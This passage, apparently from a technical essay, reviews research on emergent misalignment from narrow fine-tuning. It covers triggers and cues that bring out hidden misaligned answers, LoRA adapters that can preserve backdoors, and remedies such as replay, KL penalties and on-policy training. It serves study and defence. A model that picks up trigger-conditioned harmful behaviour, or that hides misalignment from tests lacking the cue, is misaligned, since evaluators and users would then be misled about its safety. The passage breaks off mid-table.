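Mixed training data shows a model harmful answers in one context and harmless ones in another, but this contrast is not necessary. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three open models on bad medical advice alone. Each question ended with an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag.

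| Model | Misaligned answers without the instruction | Misaligned answers with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

When Saxena trained models on bad advice without the formatting instruction, between 9.5% and 23.5% of their answers were misaligned. So including the instruction in training contained nearly all the misalignment, even though it has nothing to do with medicine and the models never saw a good answer without it. This is a strong example of the conditionalisation that Riché and Warncke described.

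Rewording the cue also produced misalignment. In one Qwen model, the original instruction produced 21.8% misalignment and two rewordings produced 11.2% and 10.0%. In another test, the training prompts told the model to begin with "it looks like a duck". Asking it to begin with "it quacks like a duck" produced slightly more misalignment than the original. A developer who blocked only the exact phrase would miss these variants.

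Containment was weaker for risky financial advice, where 6% to 16% of answers were misaligned without the cue. Adding harmless examples lowered this to between 0% and 6%. Saxena concludes from the medical results that mixing plays no role in creating the boundary, but the financial results suggest that it can strengthen a weak one. The financial rates are all multiples of 1.25%, so each may be based on only 80 answers.

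### Why mixing looked weaker for medical advice

Turner, Soligo and their team had to dilute bad medical advice to 1:12 before misalignment on the general questions disappeared. In the insecure-code mixtures, one part chat to nine parts bad data was almost enough to remove it. The two studies differ in several ways, and the form of the training data may be one of the most important differences.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close 822 real user prompts were to a harmful training set, using the model's activations from before it was trained on that set. After training, models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 in the untrained models. Open-ended prompts tended to be closer to datasets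 of bad advice, but not to insecure code. When the same content was presented as either advice or code, the code version produced about half as much misalignment on average.

The standard questions, such as what to do about an unwanted husband, ask for advice, so they are much more like the medical training questions than like coding tasks. They may therefore already contain part of the cue for a model trained on bad medical advice.

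This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek looked aligned on the standard questions after training on bad security advice mixed with chat. The type of harmless data may also matter. Turner and Soligo's team used sound advice on other subjects, while the insecure-code mixtures used more general chat. Kaczér and colleagues also used more general data, adding random harmless examples to bad medical advice with fairly good results. General chat may be closer to the standard questions than advice about cars. But the models also differed greatly in size, and no team has compared both kinds of harmless data on the same model.

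Turner and Soligo's team also checked whether the bad medical advice persisted after mixing, and little of it did. The results for the insecure-code mixtures do not include a rate of insecure code, so mixing may have weakened the intended change there too. The medical team did not test its mixed models with cues, so the models may still show some misalignment when a cue is present, despite scoring zero on general questions.

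### Building tests with matched cues

A clean result on standard questions is good evidence that the model behaves well on similar prompts, but poor evidence about prompts that resemble the training data. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that even fine-tuning on aligned examples increased four models' misalignment in matching test domains, while broader tests mostly showed no substantial increase.

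Unlike an outside tester, the developer of the medical assistant has access to the training data. The developer can list the features that the training prompts share, such as subject, length, tone, layout and system prompt, then add them one at a time to questions outside the slice. The question about the fuse box could become "I'm a nurse on night shifts. How do I rewire my fuse box?" It now mentions medicine, but the correct answer is still to call an electrician. It is important to keep the request the same. One of the maritime questions in the fish experiment changed the request as well as adding the cue, because it asked what the model would do as ruler of all fish and the oceans instead of the world.

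A cue can also change the answers of a model that has had no special training. The developer should therefore put the same pairs of questions to a control model, trained on harmless answers to similar prompts, and calculate

effect of the cue = (cued rate − uncued rate) in the new model − (cued rate − uncued rate) in the control.

This gives about 7 percentage points for the models trained on insecure code for a class, because the secure-code models stayed near zero with and without the note.

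Tests need several wordings of each cue, including its opposite. Li and colleagues found that adding a few random word pieces to the end of a standard question could greatly change how harmful the answers were, and that distance from the training data did not predict these changes. Training runs also differ, as in the Hitler experiment, so results from one model are weak evidence about the next one trained the same way. It also helps to report results for each question separately and to count the taught behaviour apart from any broader behaviour, as the judges for recipes and code made possible.

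If a cue brings the behaviour back, the developer can add training examples that contain the cue and the right answer. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried something similar with inoculated models, replacing up to half of the answers given under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The unwanted trait weakened under that prompt roughly in proportion to the share replaced, but it did not disappear. For the medical assistant, the added examples should be non-medical requests that mention nurses, tablets or hospitals, answered as the original model would answer them. Adding real medical questions answered that way would weaken the change the developer wants.

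## Low-rank adapters: does a smaller update stay where it is put?

The remedies described so far change the training data, the prompts or the loss. A developer can also limit how much of the model can change during training. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which several of the earlier experiments used because it takes little compute. It is also reputed to leave the rest of the model unchanged.

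### What an adapter does to a layer

Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of activations, h, by a matrix of weights, W. The full form of the LoRA update adds a scaling factor to the formula given earlier:

W' = W + (α/r)BA.

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. At rank r = 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The developer trains only 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until training begins.

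The developer also chooses α, which scales the whole update. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a series of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the formula divides α by the rank. BA is a sum of r pieces, each of rank 1, and at the first training step every piece gets the same update on average, so dividing by r keeps early updates about the same size at any rank.

For a given input, the adapter changes the layer's output by

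(α/r)B(Ah).

The matrix A computes r weighted sums of the activations, and B turns them into a change in the layer's output. An input is unaffected if all r sums are zero, but training on medical examples does nothing to make them zero for a question about football.

LoRA trains few numbers. People often merge this with the claim that it changes behaviour on few inputs, which doesn't follow. Training few numbers doesn't even mean changing few weights, because the product BA has 16.8 million entries, and adding it to W usually changes nearly all of W's weights.

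In the two-parameter illustration, the update is a single row of two numbers, so it has rank 1 unless both are zero. The updates (4, 4) and (0, 8) therefore have the same rank, but the first gave half of all non-medical inputs the new behaviour, while the second kept it within medicine. Turner and Soligo's team found something similar in a real model, where adapters of equal rank could hold either the narrow solution or the general one.

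### Does a model forget less when it learns as much?

LoRA's reputation for limiting forgetting comes largely from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), in which Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, an open model, on code or mathematics and then tested it on common sense and school science. A higher score in the table means less forgetting.

| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Rank |
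|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 0.545 | 0.617 | 256 |
| Code, instructions with answers | 0.414 | 0.509 | 64 |
| Maths, raw text | 0.613 | 0.616 | 256 |
| Maths, instructions with answers | 0.559 | 0.567 | 256 |

LoRA had a clear advantage after training on code and almost none after training on maths. It also learned less, which could explain some of the advantage.

Thinking Machines then showed that LoRA can learn as much as full fine-tuning. The team trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate separately for each setting. On instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size, high-rank adapters reached about the same loss as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters did too, until they ran out of capacity. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses one learning rate for both can put either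 method at a disadvantage.

Even a rank-1 adapter was enough for reinforcement learning. About 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits of information if each attempt is marked only right or wrong, while a rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million trained numbers.

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning when both methods learn a task equally well. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa-base, a small older language model, on six classification tasks until both methods reached equivalent accuracy. The LoRA models still forgot less of their original language modelling.

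*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports almost no difference between full fine-tuning and a rank-16 adapter in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On each of four sets of exam questions, the number of items learned differed by at most two. The forgetting rate on medical questions was 46.5% with full fine-tuning and 50.4% with the adapter. On the other three sets, the rates differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

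In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), a rank-8 LoRA adapter lowered a reasoning model's scores on two coding benchmarks significantly more than full fine-tuning did. One explanation the paper offers is that the adapter was too small to fit the new data, so part of the drop may come from poor learning rather than forgetting.

Training settings may explain some of the disagreement. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that changing α could make forgetting much worse without changing accuracy on the new task. At high learning rates, LoRA models forgot more than fully fine-tuned ones. The survey *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites work in which LoRA changed the model's output probabilities less than full fine-tuning did during instruction training, and other work in which LoRA was more sensitive to the learning rate. So a developer can't assume that an adapter will protect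 the rest of the model at every setting.

The most careful recent comparison covers only adapters. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on maths and code with six kinds of adapter. They gave each kind about the same number of trained parameters, tuned its learning rate and trained it three times. They measured forgetting by the rise in loss on Wikipedia text.

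Plain LoRA most consistently forgot the least. After coding training, Llama's loss on general text rose by 0.011 with LoRA and 0.043 with PiSSA, a variant that starts its adapter from the strongest directions in W. A rise of 0.011 is small, making the typical word piece about 1% less likely. PiSSA forgot more but scored higher than LoRA on one of the two coding tests (40.5% against 37.0%, from 31.7% before training). In Qwen, the rises in loss were much smaller, but the coding scores also hardly changed, so there was little learning to weigh against the forgetting.

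Li, Lu and Liu also reviewed 64 papers that propose adapter methods. Only nine clearly trained both the new method and the main method it was compared with more than once and reported the resulting uncertainty, which is a good reason to distrust small differences between methods in this literature.

Retention can also be a drawback, because a model may keep behaviour the developer wants to remove. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears when a prompt contains a particular trigger. According to *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), later full fine-tuning tends to overwrite backdoors, while LoRA often leaves them working. For the medical assistant, an adapter might preserve its ability to write good code but also some of its old habit of sending people to a doctor.

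### The size and direction of the update

If the number of trained parameters doesn't settle how much a model forgets, something else about the update must. Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for it with the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces ordered by strength:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each σ is the strength of a piece, and the vectors u and v give its direction. After full fine-tuning, the strongest pieces closely matched those of the original matrix. After LoRA, the matrix had strong new pieces that resembled none of the originals. The researchers call these intruder dimensions.

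In a set of RoBERTa runs, models with more intruder dimensions tended to have a higher loss on the kind of text they were originally trained on (a rank correlation of 0.971). The number of intruder dimensions had no significant relation to accuracy on the new task. In a Llama 2 7B model trained on maths, the researchers then cut the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 0.1%.

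As a control, they shrank original pieces of similar strength, which increased forgetting. But shrinking an original piece removes something the model had before training, so shrinking the whole adapter by an equal amount would be a fairer comparison.

Li, Lu and Liu tried a related repair, restoring the original directions of the strongest pieces. For all six kinds of adapter, this reduced forgetting more than restoring the middle or weakest pieces did. How much of the new skill was lost varied widely. With LoRA, maths accuracy fell by about one percentage point in Qwen and 27 points in Llama. Forgetting may well be concentrated in the strong directions, but in Llama much of the new skill was there too, so a developer can't count on reducing the forgetting without losing the skill.

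*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) gives some theoretical support to the idea that the size of an update matters. It analyses a toy transformer, and its results suggest that forgetting begins once the norm of the update passes a threshold, and that the number of layers also matters. But some measures of size can mislead. In the largest Llama setting that Li, Lu and Liu tested, PiSSA caused more forgetting than LoRA, even though it disturbed the geometry of the weights less by two measures.

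### Rank and leakage

Training very few numbers can cause broad misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that work from 2025 produced it with a single rank-1 adapter. On the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix above, such an adapter would have 8,192 trained numbers.

Low rank doesn't mean a weak update, though. *An Emergent Mirage* describes two setups for Qwen2.5-14B, one with a single rank-1 adapter and α = 256, the other with rank-32 adapters throughout the model and α = 64. Each setup multiplies its adapters' updates by α/r, where r is the rank. This factor is 256 in the first setup and 2 in the second, so the rank-1 adapter's update is scaled 128 times as much, although it can act in only one direction.

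In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) tested whether higher rank brings more leakage. They trained Gemma3-4B, a small model that accepts images and text, on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. Then they gave it 250 ordinary questions about unrelated images and 150 text prompts. Another model scored each answer for misalignment from 0 to 100.

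| Rank | Questions about images | Text prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39.1 | 1.2 |
| 128 | 70.7 | 41.2 |
| 256 | 71.4 | not given here |

The untrained model scored 1.4 on the image questions, so at rank 8 the change had already spread to unrelated images, though hardly at all to text. Because all the training examples contained an image, this resembles the cue effects in other models. A developer who tested only with text would have called the rank-8 model safe.

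The rise with rank is harder to interpret. Gulati and Raval set α equal to r, so the factor α/r was always 1, and they kept the learning rate fixed. Thinking Machines' argument implies that the first update at rank 128 should be about 16 times as large as at rank 8, so the experiment changed the size of the update along with its rank. Both test sets also lay outside the trained subject, so they don't show whether the higher-rank models had simply learned the racist answers better. In other experiments, a behaviour tended to spread more as it grew stronger.

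The scores are also on the high side, because Gulati and Raval kept the worst of three answers to each question and told the judge to choose the higher score when in doubt. Averaging the three answers gave the same trend. One answer that scored 95 described a skydiving scene that had nothing to do with the image, which looks more like a sign of damage to the model than of malice. The paper also reports the rank 8 score, 39.12 ± 1.51, as the result of a different experiment in which only 10% of the data was harmful, so one of the two may be a mistake.

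A better test would match the models on how well they had learned the narrow behaviour and then compare leakage at each rank.

### Training only some of the layers

The developer can also choose where in the network to put the adapters. Earlier studies suggested that multilingual models process a text in its own language in the first layers, work mostly in English in the middle layers, and translate back in the last ones. Owodunni and Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, therefore put rank-8 adapters on the first ten layers and the last two, and froze the other transformer layers. They also trained the tables that convert between words and activations.

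Llama 3.1 8B was trained on new languages, with about 1.2 billion tokens for each. The table shows its accuracy on a cause-and-effect reasoning test after training on Swahili.

| Training | Swahili (new) | English | Spanish | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 87.0 | 81.4 | 57.6 |
| All weights | 66.8 | 72.0 | 57.4 | 55.6 |
| First and last layer, all their weights | 66.0 | 83.0 | 60.2 | 57.6 |
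| LoRA on every layer | 66.2 | 88.0 | 70.6 | 56.6 |
| LoRA on the first ten and last two layers | 64.6 | 87.0 | 69.6 | 57.8 |

On this test, LoRA improved the model's Swahili nearly as much as training all the weights did, and it preserved far more of the model's ability in the other languages. Restricting LoRA to selected layers added little. Owodunni and Kumar found that the restricted version retained the older languages best overall across their experiments, and they concluded that it also learned the least.

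Even with LoRA, Spanish scores fell by more than ten points while English scores stayed the same. A developer who checked only English would have seen no forgetting. We can conclude little from the Thai scores, because the model never scored far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Adapting only certain layers confines the change to one stage of the computation. This helps when the model processes the targeted kind of input at its own stage, as it may with a language. Nobody has shown that it does so with medicine, and questions about football pass through the same twelve layers. Restricting the layers can also limit what the adapters learn. Soligo's late-layer adapters learned little of the bad medical advice.

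### A separate adapter with a switch

Because LoRA leaves W untouched, the developer can turn the adapter off. Thinking Machines explains that one server can keep many adapters in memory and apply a different one to each request. The developer could train a medical adapter and add a router, a program that classifies each request and turns the adapter on only for medical ones. With the adapter off, the model is exactly the original, so its KL divergence from the original is zero and none of its earlier abilities are lost.

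Using a router to decide which requests get the adapter confines the change to those requests, but the router may not select the right ones. In an invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 requests are medical. A lenient router that recognises 95% of the medical requests and wrongly selects 2% of the others applies the adapter to 950 medical requests and 1,980 others. A strict router that recognises 80% and wrongly selects 0.1% applies it to 800 medical requests and 99 others.

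| Router | Medical requests, adapter on | Medical requests missed | Other requests, adapter on | Medical share of the adapter's requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 950 | 50 | 1,980 | 32% |
| Strict | 800 | 200 | 99 | 89% |

The lenient router routes about 98% of all requests correctly, but two thirds of the requests it sends to the medical adapter aren't medical. There are 99 other requests for every medical one, so even a small error rate among them produces more mistakes than there are medical requests. The strict router nearly eliminates this problem, but one in five medical questions then gets the old answer.

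A wrongly selected request leaks only if the adapter changes the answer. If f is the share of other requests that the router wrongly selects, and q is the share of those on which the new behaviour then appears, the leakage is

f × q.

Suppose the adapter has the fault in the two-parameter illustration and shows the new behaviour on half of all non-medical inputs. It would affect 49,500 of the 99,000 other requests if left on all the time, but 990 behind the lenient router. The router also reduces coverage of medical requests. If it passes on 95% of them and the adapter gives the new kind of answer to 98% of those it receives, coverage is 0.95 × 0.98, or 93%.

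Multiplying averages probably makes the router look better than it is. The router will tend to make mistakes on requests that look medical, such as the nurse's question about her fuse box, and a medical adapter is also most likely to leak on those requests. To estimate the leakage properly, the developer has to run the router and the adapter together on borderline requests and count the answers that change.

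Some requests belong to more than one category. A nurse who asks for a spreadsheet that calculates doses needs the new medical behaviour and the old coding ability in one answer, and that answer will lack any coding ability that the adapter damaged. Conversations can also change subject. If the router runs only at the start, the adapter stays on when a chat moves from ibuprofen to wiring. If it runs at each message, the adapter's earlier answers stay in the original model's context, and the model may imitate them.

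In some cases the developer doesn't need a classifier to decide when to use an adapter. If users choose a personality from a menu, the system can load the adapter for that personality with no risk of misclassifying their choice. A hospital's own version of the assistant could also keep the medical adapter on permanently. The adapter might then make the assistant answer the staff's questions about fuse boxes directly too, but it wouldn't affect anyone else's answers.

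### Merging and stacking adapters

A developer who doesn't want to maintain a router can merge the adapter by calculating W + (α/r)BA once and using the result as the new weights. The update then acts on every request, not just those a router would select, so behaviour on other inputs is preserved only to the extent that the adapter itself leaves it unchanged.

Merging adapters one after another can also raise the rank of the total change. Six rank-8 updates can add up to a change of rank as high as 48, and each starts from weights that the earlier ones have altered. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter after each task and starting a new one. Before every test they retrained the small output layer for that task, to measure damage deeper in the model. LoRA models lost performance on earlier tasks faster than fully fine-tuned ones, and those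 with the lowest ranks lost it fastest. The LoRA models had also accumulated intruder dimensions with each task. Shuttleworth and colleagues conclude that keeping adapters separate is safer.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite result for BERT-base, a similar small model. Over a sequence of tasks, average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, across five repeats. But final average accuracy was higher with full fine-tuning (64.5%) than with LoRA (59.5%). The two studies used different models and tasks, so it is hard to say why they disagree about forgetting. Neither shows directly what would happen in a large chat model.

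Owodunni and Kumar compared two ways of adding a second language. They either trained one model on Galician and then Swahili, or trained a separate copy of the original model on each language and averaged the weights. The table gives results on the same test of cause and effect for both methods and for training on the two languages together.

| Method | Swahili (new) | Galician (new) | English | Spanish |
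|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.0 | 57.6 | 87.0 | 81.4 |
| Both languages together | 63.4 | 60.8 | 86.0 | 76.8 |
| Galician, then Swahili | 59.4 | 61.8 | 81.0 | 74.4 |
| Trained separately, then averaged | 58.2 | 60.2 | 87.0 | 78.8 |

Averaging preserved English and Spanish best and taught the least Swahili. The arithmetic makes this likely. If the two updates are Δ₁ and Δ₂, the average of the two models is

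W + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂,

so each update has half its strength, and with ten categories each would have a tenth. One set of results for the averaged model needs checking. On a test of paraphrases, its scores are identical to the original model's in five of six languages, to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

Averaging is therefore a poor substitute for separate adapters when a developer has several slices. It weakens each intended change more as the number of slices grows, and it still applies all the changes to every request. Training on all the slices together did best here for the new languages, but the developer must have all the data at once and retrain whenever a new slice arrives.

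## Replay of old data, penalties for drift, and training on the model's own answers

An adapter limits how much of the model can change, but nothing in its training represents the behaviour the developer wants to keep. Replay adds examples of that behaviour by mixing old training data, or a substitute for it, into the new data. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), replay is the most widely adopted defence against forgetting.

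OpenAI used a form of replay in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning from human feedback had lowered the model's scores on some public tests, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. OpenAI kept training the model on samples of ordinary text during that stage, which made the drops smaller.

### Replay as a combined loss

With replay, the developer minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

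L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ · L_old(θ).

L_new is the usual loss on the new examples, L_old is a loss on the replayed ones, and λ sets how much the replayed ones count.

In the two-parameter illustration, training on medical examples alone left *a* and *b* at 4, and half of all non-medical answers showed the new behaviour. Suppose the developer now adds non-medical examples that show the behaviour 1.8% of the time, as the original model did. To give the medical training a fixed end point, suppose also that 98.2% of the medical examples show it. The replay loss pushes *a* down with a strength of λ times the gap between the current rate and the old one:

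λ · (0.5 − 0.018) = 0.482λ.

Replay doesn't push *b*, because m is 0 on every replayed example. As *a* falls, the rate on medical inputs falls too, and the medical examples push both weights back up. Replay counteracts this push only on *a*, so *b* keeps rising while *a* keeps falling, and training ends at a = 0 and b = 8. This is the confined solution, and training reaches it for any positive λ. Replay's push on *a* weakens as *a* shrinks (at a = 1 it is only 0.029λ), so the last of the leakage disappears slowly, but a larger λ speeds this up.

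Without *b*, replay can't do this. A model with only the shared weight must show the behaviour at the same rate on every input, and the combined loss is lowest when that rate is

(0.982 + 0.018λ) / (1 + λ),

or 50% for λ = 1 and 10.6% for λ = 10. Every reduction in leakage then costs the same amount of the intended change. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar result for a toy model that has no input to tell old situations from new ones. Fine-tuning on new data alone drives the share of old behaviour to zero, and with replay it settles at exactly the replayed fraction of the data. A language model can usually tell a medical question from one about football, so its result need not follow the proportions of the mixture.

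### How much old data, and where to get it

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 205 million weights on general educational text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens (word pieces) of mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the new material but made it worse at predicting the old text. Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter taught it less than ordinary fine-tuning did and caused more forgetting. Replaying old data during fine-tuning nearly eliminated the forgetting.

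By default, the team used one replayed sequence for every four new ones, and in this experiment λ was 10. If each part of the loss is an average over its own sequences, a replayed sequence counts 40 times as much as a new one, and the replayed text has 91% of the total weight despite being a fifth of the data. A developer therefore needs to know both λ and the ratio of old data to new to work out how much the replayed text counts.

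The team compared two replay losses. One was the ordinary loss for predicting the next token of the old text. The other was the KL divergence from the original model on the same text, which worked slightly better. When the original model itself wrote the replayed text, the two losses have the same gradient on average, because

KL( p_old ‖ p_θ ) = average of [ log p_old(x) − log p_θ(x) ] over texts x written by the old model,

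and the first term doesn't depend on the new weights. The KL version gives steadier updates, because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens instead of treating the sampled one as the only right answer.

Developers who start from an open model rarely have its original training data. Marek and colleagues tested two substitutes while teaching Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. The first was public training data from OLMo 3, a different model. The second was text that Llama generated when given only the marker that opens a document. This text resembled Llama's original training data and included the beginnings of a medical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program.

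With a KL penalty, either substitute almost eliminated the fall in accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Next-token training on the OLMo data, however, caused more forgetting than no replay. The team suggests that this training forced Llama to learn a new kind of text as well as Verilog, whereas the KL penalty only trains the model to keep its old predictions.

Replay does not have to slow down new learning. Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that replaying general text made fine-tuning up to 1.87 times as data-efficient on the target task in models with 150 million weights. In models with 8 billion weights, replay raised success at navigating websites by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. A low learning rate reduces forgetting but needs proportionally more steps. Marek and colleagues found that replay let them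 save time by using a high rate without the usual forgetting.

Replay worked badly when the model had no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with only 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, then taught it Spanish. Even with a KL penalty, it could only improve its Spanish by getting worse at English. A model of the same kind that had seen far less text learned Spanish without that loss. The one-weight case showed the same problem on a smaller scale. Changing how directly an assistant answers medical questions should need much less capacity than learning a language, so capacity is probably not the main obstacle for our developer. But most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million weights, and only the Verilog test used one with a billion.

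### What the sample leaves out

Replay protects a behaviour only if the replayed examples elicit it or something close to it. Suppose one request in 10,000 is a plea for help from someone in danger at home. A random sample of 1,000 old requests has a 90% chance of containing none of these pleas, and a sample of 10,000 still has a 37% chance. When a sample contains none, the loss on it can stay near zero while the model's answers to such pleas change completely.

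The essays and Python programs that a model writes freely may preserve its general knowledge, but they contain few refusals of requests for malware. The Verilog experiment measured knowledge, so it doesn't show whether Llama still refused what it had refused before. The developer of the medical assistant would do better to collect prompts on many subjects and have the old model answer them. The poisonous fish recipes showed how a change can spread to inputs near the slice that the training data doesn't cover, so the prompts should include plenty from just outside the slice.

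### Penalties for moving away from the old model

Some methods discourage change without replaying old examples throughout training. The classic one is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. After the old training, the developer estimates how much each weight matters to the old behaviour. During the new training, each weight then pays a penalty for moving, in proportion to its importance:

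L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ F_k (θ_k − θ_k,old)², summed over all weights k.

F_k is the Fisher information of weight k. To compute it, the developer takes the slope of the log-probability of an output with respect to that weight, squares it, and averages over old examples. A weight that hardly affects old outputs has an F_k near zero, so it can change freely.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive a penalty of the same form from KL divergence. The KL divergence on old inputs has its minimum, zero, at the old weights, so its slope there is also zero. For small changes in the weights, it is therefore approximately quadratic, with coefficients given by the Fisher information. Ignoring interactions between pairs of weights leaves one coefficient per weight, which gives the formula above.

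In the two-parameter illustration, the Fisher information on non-medical inputs is 0.018 × 0.982 = 0.0177 for *a* and exactly zero for *b*. The penalty therefore discourages changes to the shared weight and leaves the medical one free to change, as the developer wants. But it approximates the KL divergence well only for small changes. At *a* = 1, the sum (without λ) is 0.009, close to the true value of 0.012. At *a* = 4 it is 0.14, against a true value of 0.60. The developer also needs old inputs at least once, to compute *F*, and *F* doesn't reflect behaviour that those inputs didn't bring out.

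A direct KL penalty towards the old model avoids the approximation, but its effect depends heavily on which inputs it is applied to. Turner and Soligo's team applied one to examples outside the slice to confine a model's bad advice to medical questions. In reinforcement learning, developers often apply the penalty to the new task's prompts, mainly to stop the model from drifting into strange answers that happen to score well. Luo and colleagues argue that these are the wrong prompts for preventing forgetting, which depends on how the model changes on old tasks. In their experiments, the standard penalty didn't reduce forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn.

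They also prove a limit on how much an old score can fall. If D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task, H the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and B the range of possible scores, then

fall in score ≤ B · √(H · D / 2).

For scores between 0 and 1 and answers of 100 tokens, the bound guarantees a fall of at most 10 percentage points only if D, the divergence per token, is 0.0002 or less. The bound covers the worst case, and real losses may be far smaller, but a small divergence per token guarantees little for long answers.

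### RL's Razor

Developers can also reduce forgetting by changing where the training answers come from. In SFT, they usually come from people or another model, whereas in RL the model being trained generates them itself (on-policy data). In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions, and choosing the right command for a software tool.

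The team trained many models for each task and method, using different settings, so that they could compare SFT and RL at the same accuracy on the new task. RL used no KL penalty, and its reward depended only on whether an answer was right. For SFT, the mathematics answers came from DeepSeek R1 and the chemistry answers from GPT-4o. The team measured forgetting as the fall in average score on six benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, following instructions and coding.

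As accuracy on the new task rose, the old scores stayed nearly constant with RL but fell with SFT. The fall was sharpest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large drop in the old scores. Larger versions of Qwen 2.5, with 7 and 14 billion weights, started from higher scores but showed the same trade-off under SFT on the chemistry task.

To find the cause, the team built a small network that classifies images of digits as even or odd. It answers with a digit, and any digit of the right parity counts as correct, so many different sets of probabilities give perfect accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 20% for an image of a 4. Its answer is already always correct, so RL has nothing to change. But if every even image is labelled 0 for SFT, training might raise the probability of 0 to 96% and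 lower each of the others to 1%. Accuracy stays the same, while the KL divergence from the original rises to 2.1.

The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the team measured how much of that it forgot. When they plotted forgetting against the KL divergence from the original network on the *new* task, the results for SFT and RL fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Measures of how far the weights had moved gave an R² between 0.34 and 0.58, with the 0.58 coming from weighting the movements by Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation does.

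In the language models, the R² was 0.71. The team attributes the weaker fit to noise in estimating both quantities. The KL divergence and forgetting may also rise together without either causing the other, because longer or more aggressive training can increase both.

The best evidence against that explanation is the oracle test. For each digit image, the team calculated which probabilities would give perfect accuracy with the least KL divergence from the original network, and drew SFT labels from them. SFT on these labels forgot even less than RL. RL therefore has no special protection against forgetting. The choice of target answers made the difference, and SFT can use good targets too if somebody can find them. Nobody can compute the oracle directly for a language model because there are far too many possible answers, so this test exists only for the small network.

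Why would RL tend to find nearby solutions? Let p be the original model and C the set of correct answers. For any model q that gives only correct answers,

KL( q ‖ p ) = KL( q ‖ p(· | C) ) − log p(C).

The last term is fixed, and the first is zero when q equals p(· | C), the original model restricted to its own correct answers. If the original model is right 40% of the time, the nearest model that is always right is at a distance of −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92. Sampling answers and reinforcing the correct ones moves the model towards that point. A teacher's answers can be just as correct but much less likely under p, and training on such answers moves the model further from the original. The full proof needs conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. It also uses the divergence from the new model to the old one, whereas the divergence from the old model to the new one best predicted forgetting.

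### Retaining by Doing

In *Retaining by Doing* (2026, first version October 2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on one of three tasks, then tested it on the other two, a mathematics test and two safety tests. A larger Llama model wrote the answers for SFT. For RL they used GRPO, which scores several answers to each question and compares them with one another. The table gives changes in percentage points, with the drop averaged over the tasks the model was not trained on.

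| Model | Trained on | SFT: gain | SFT: drop elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
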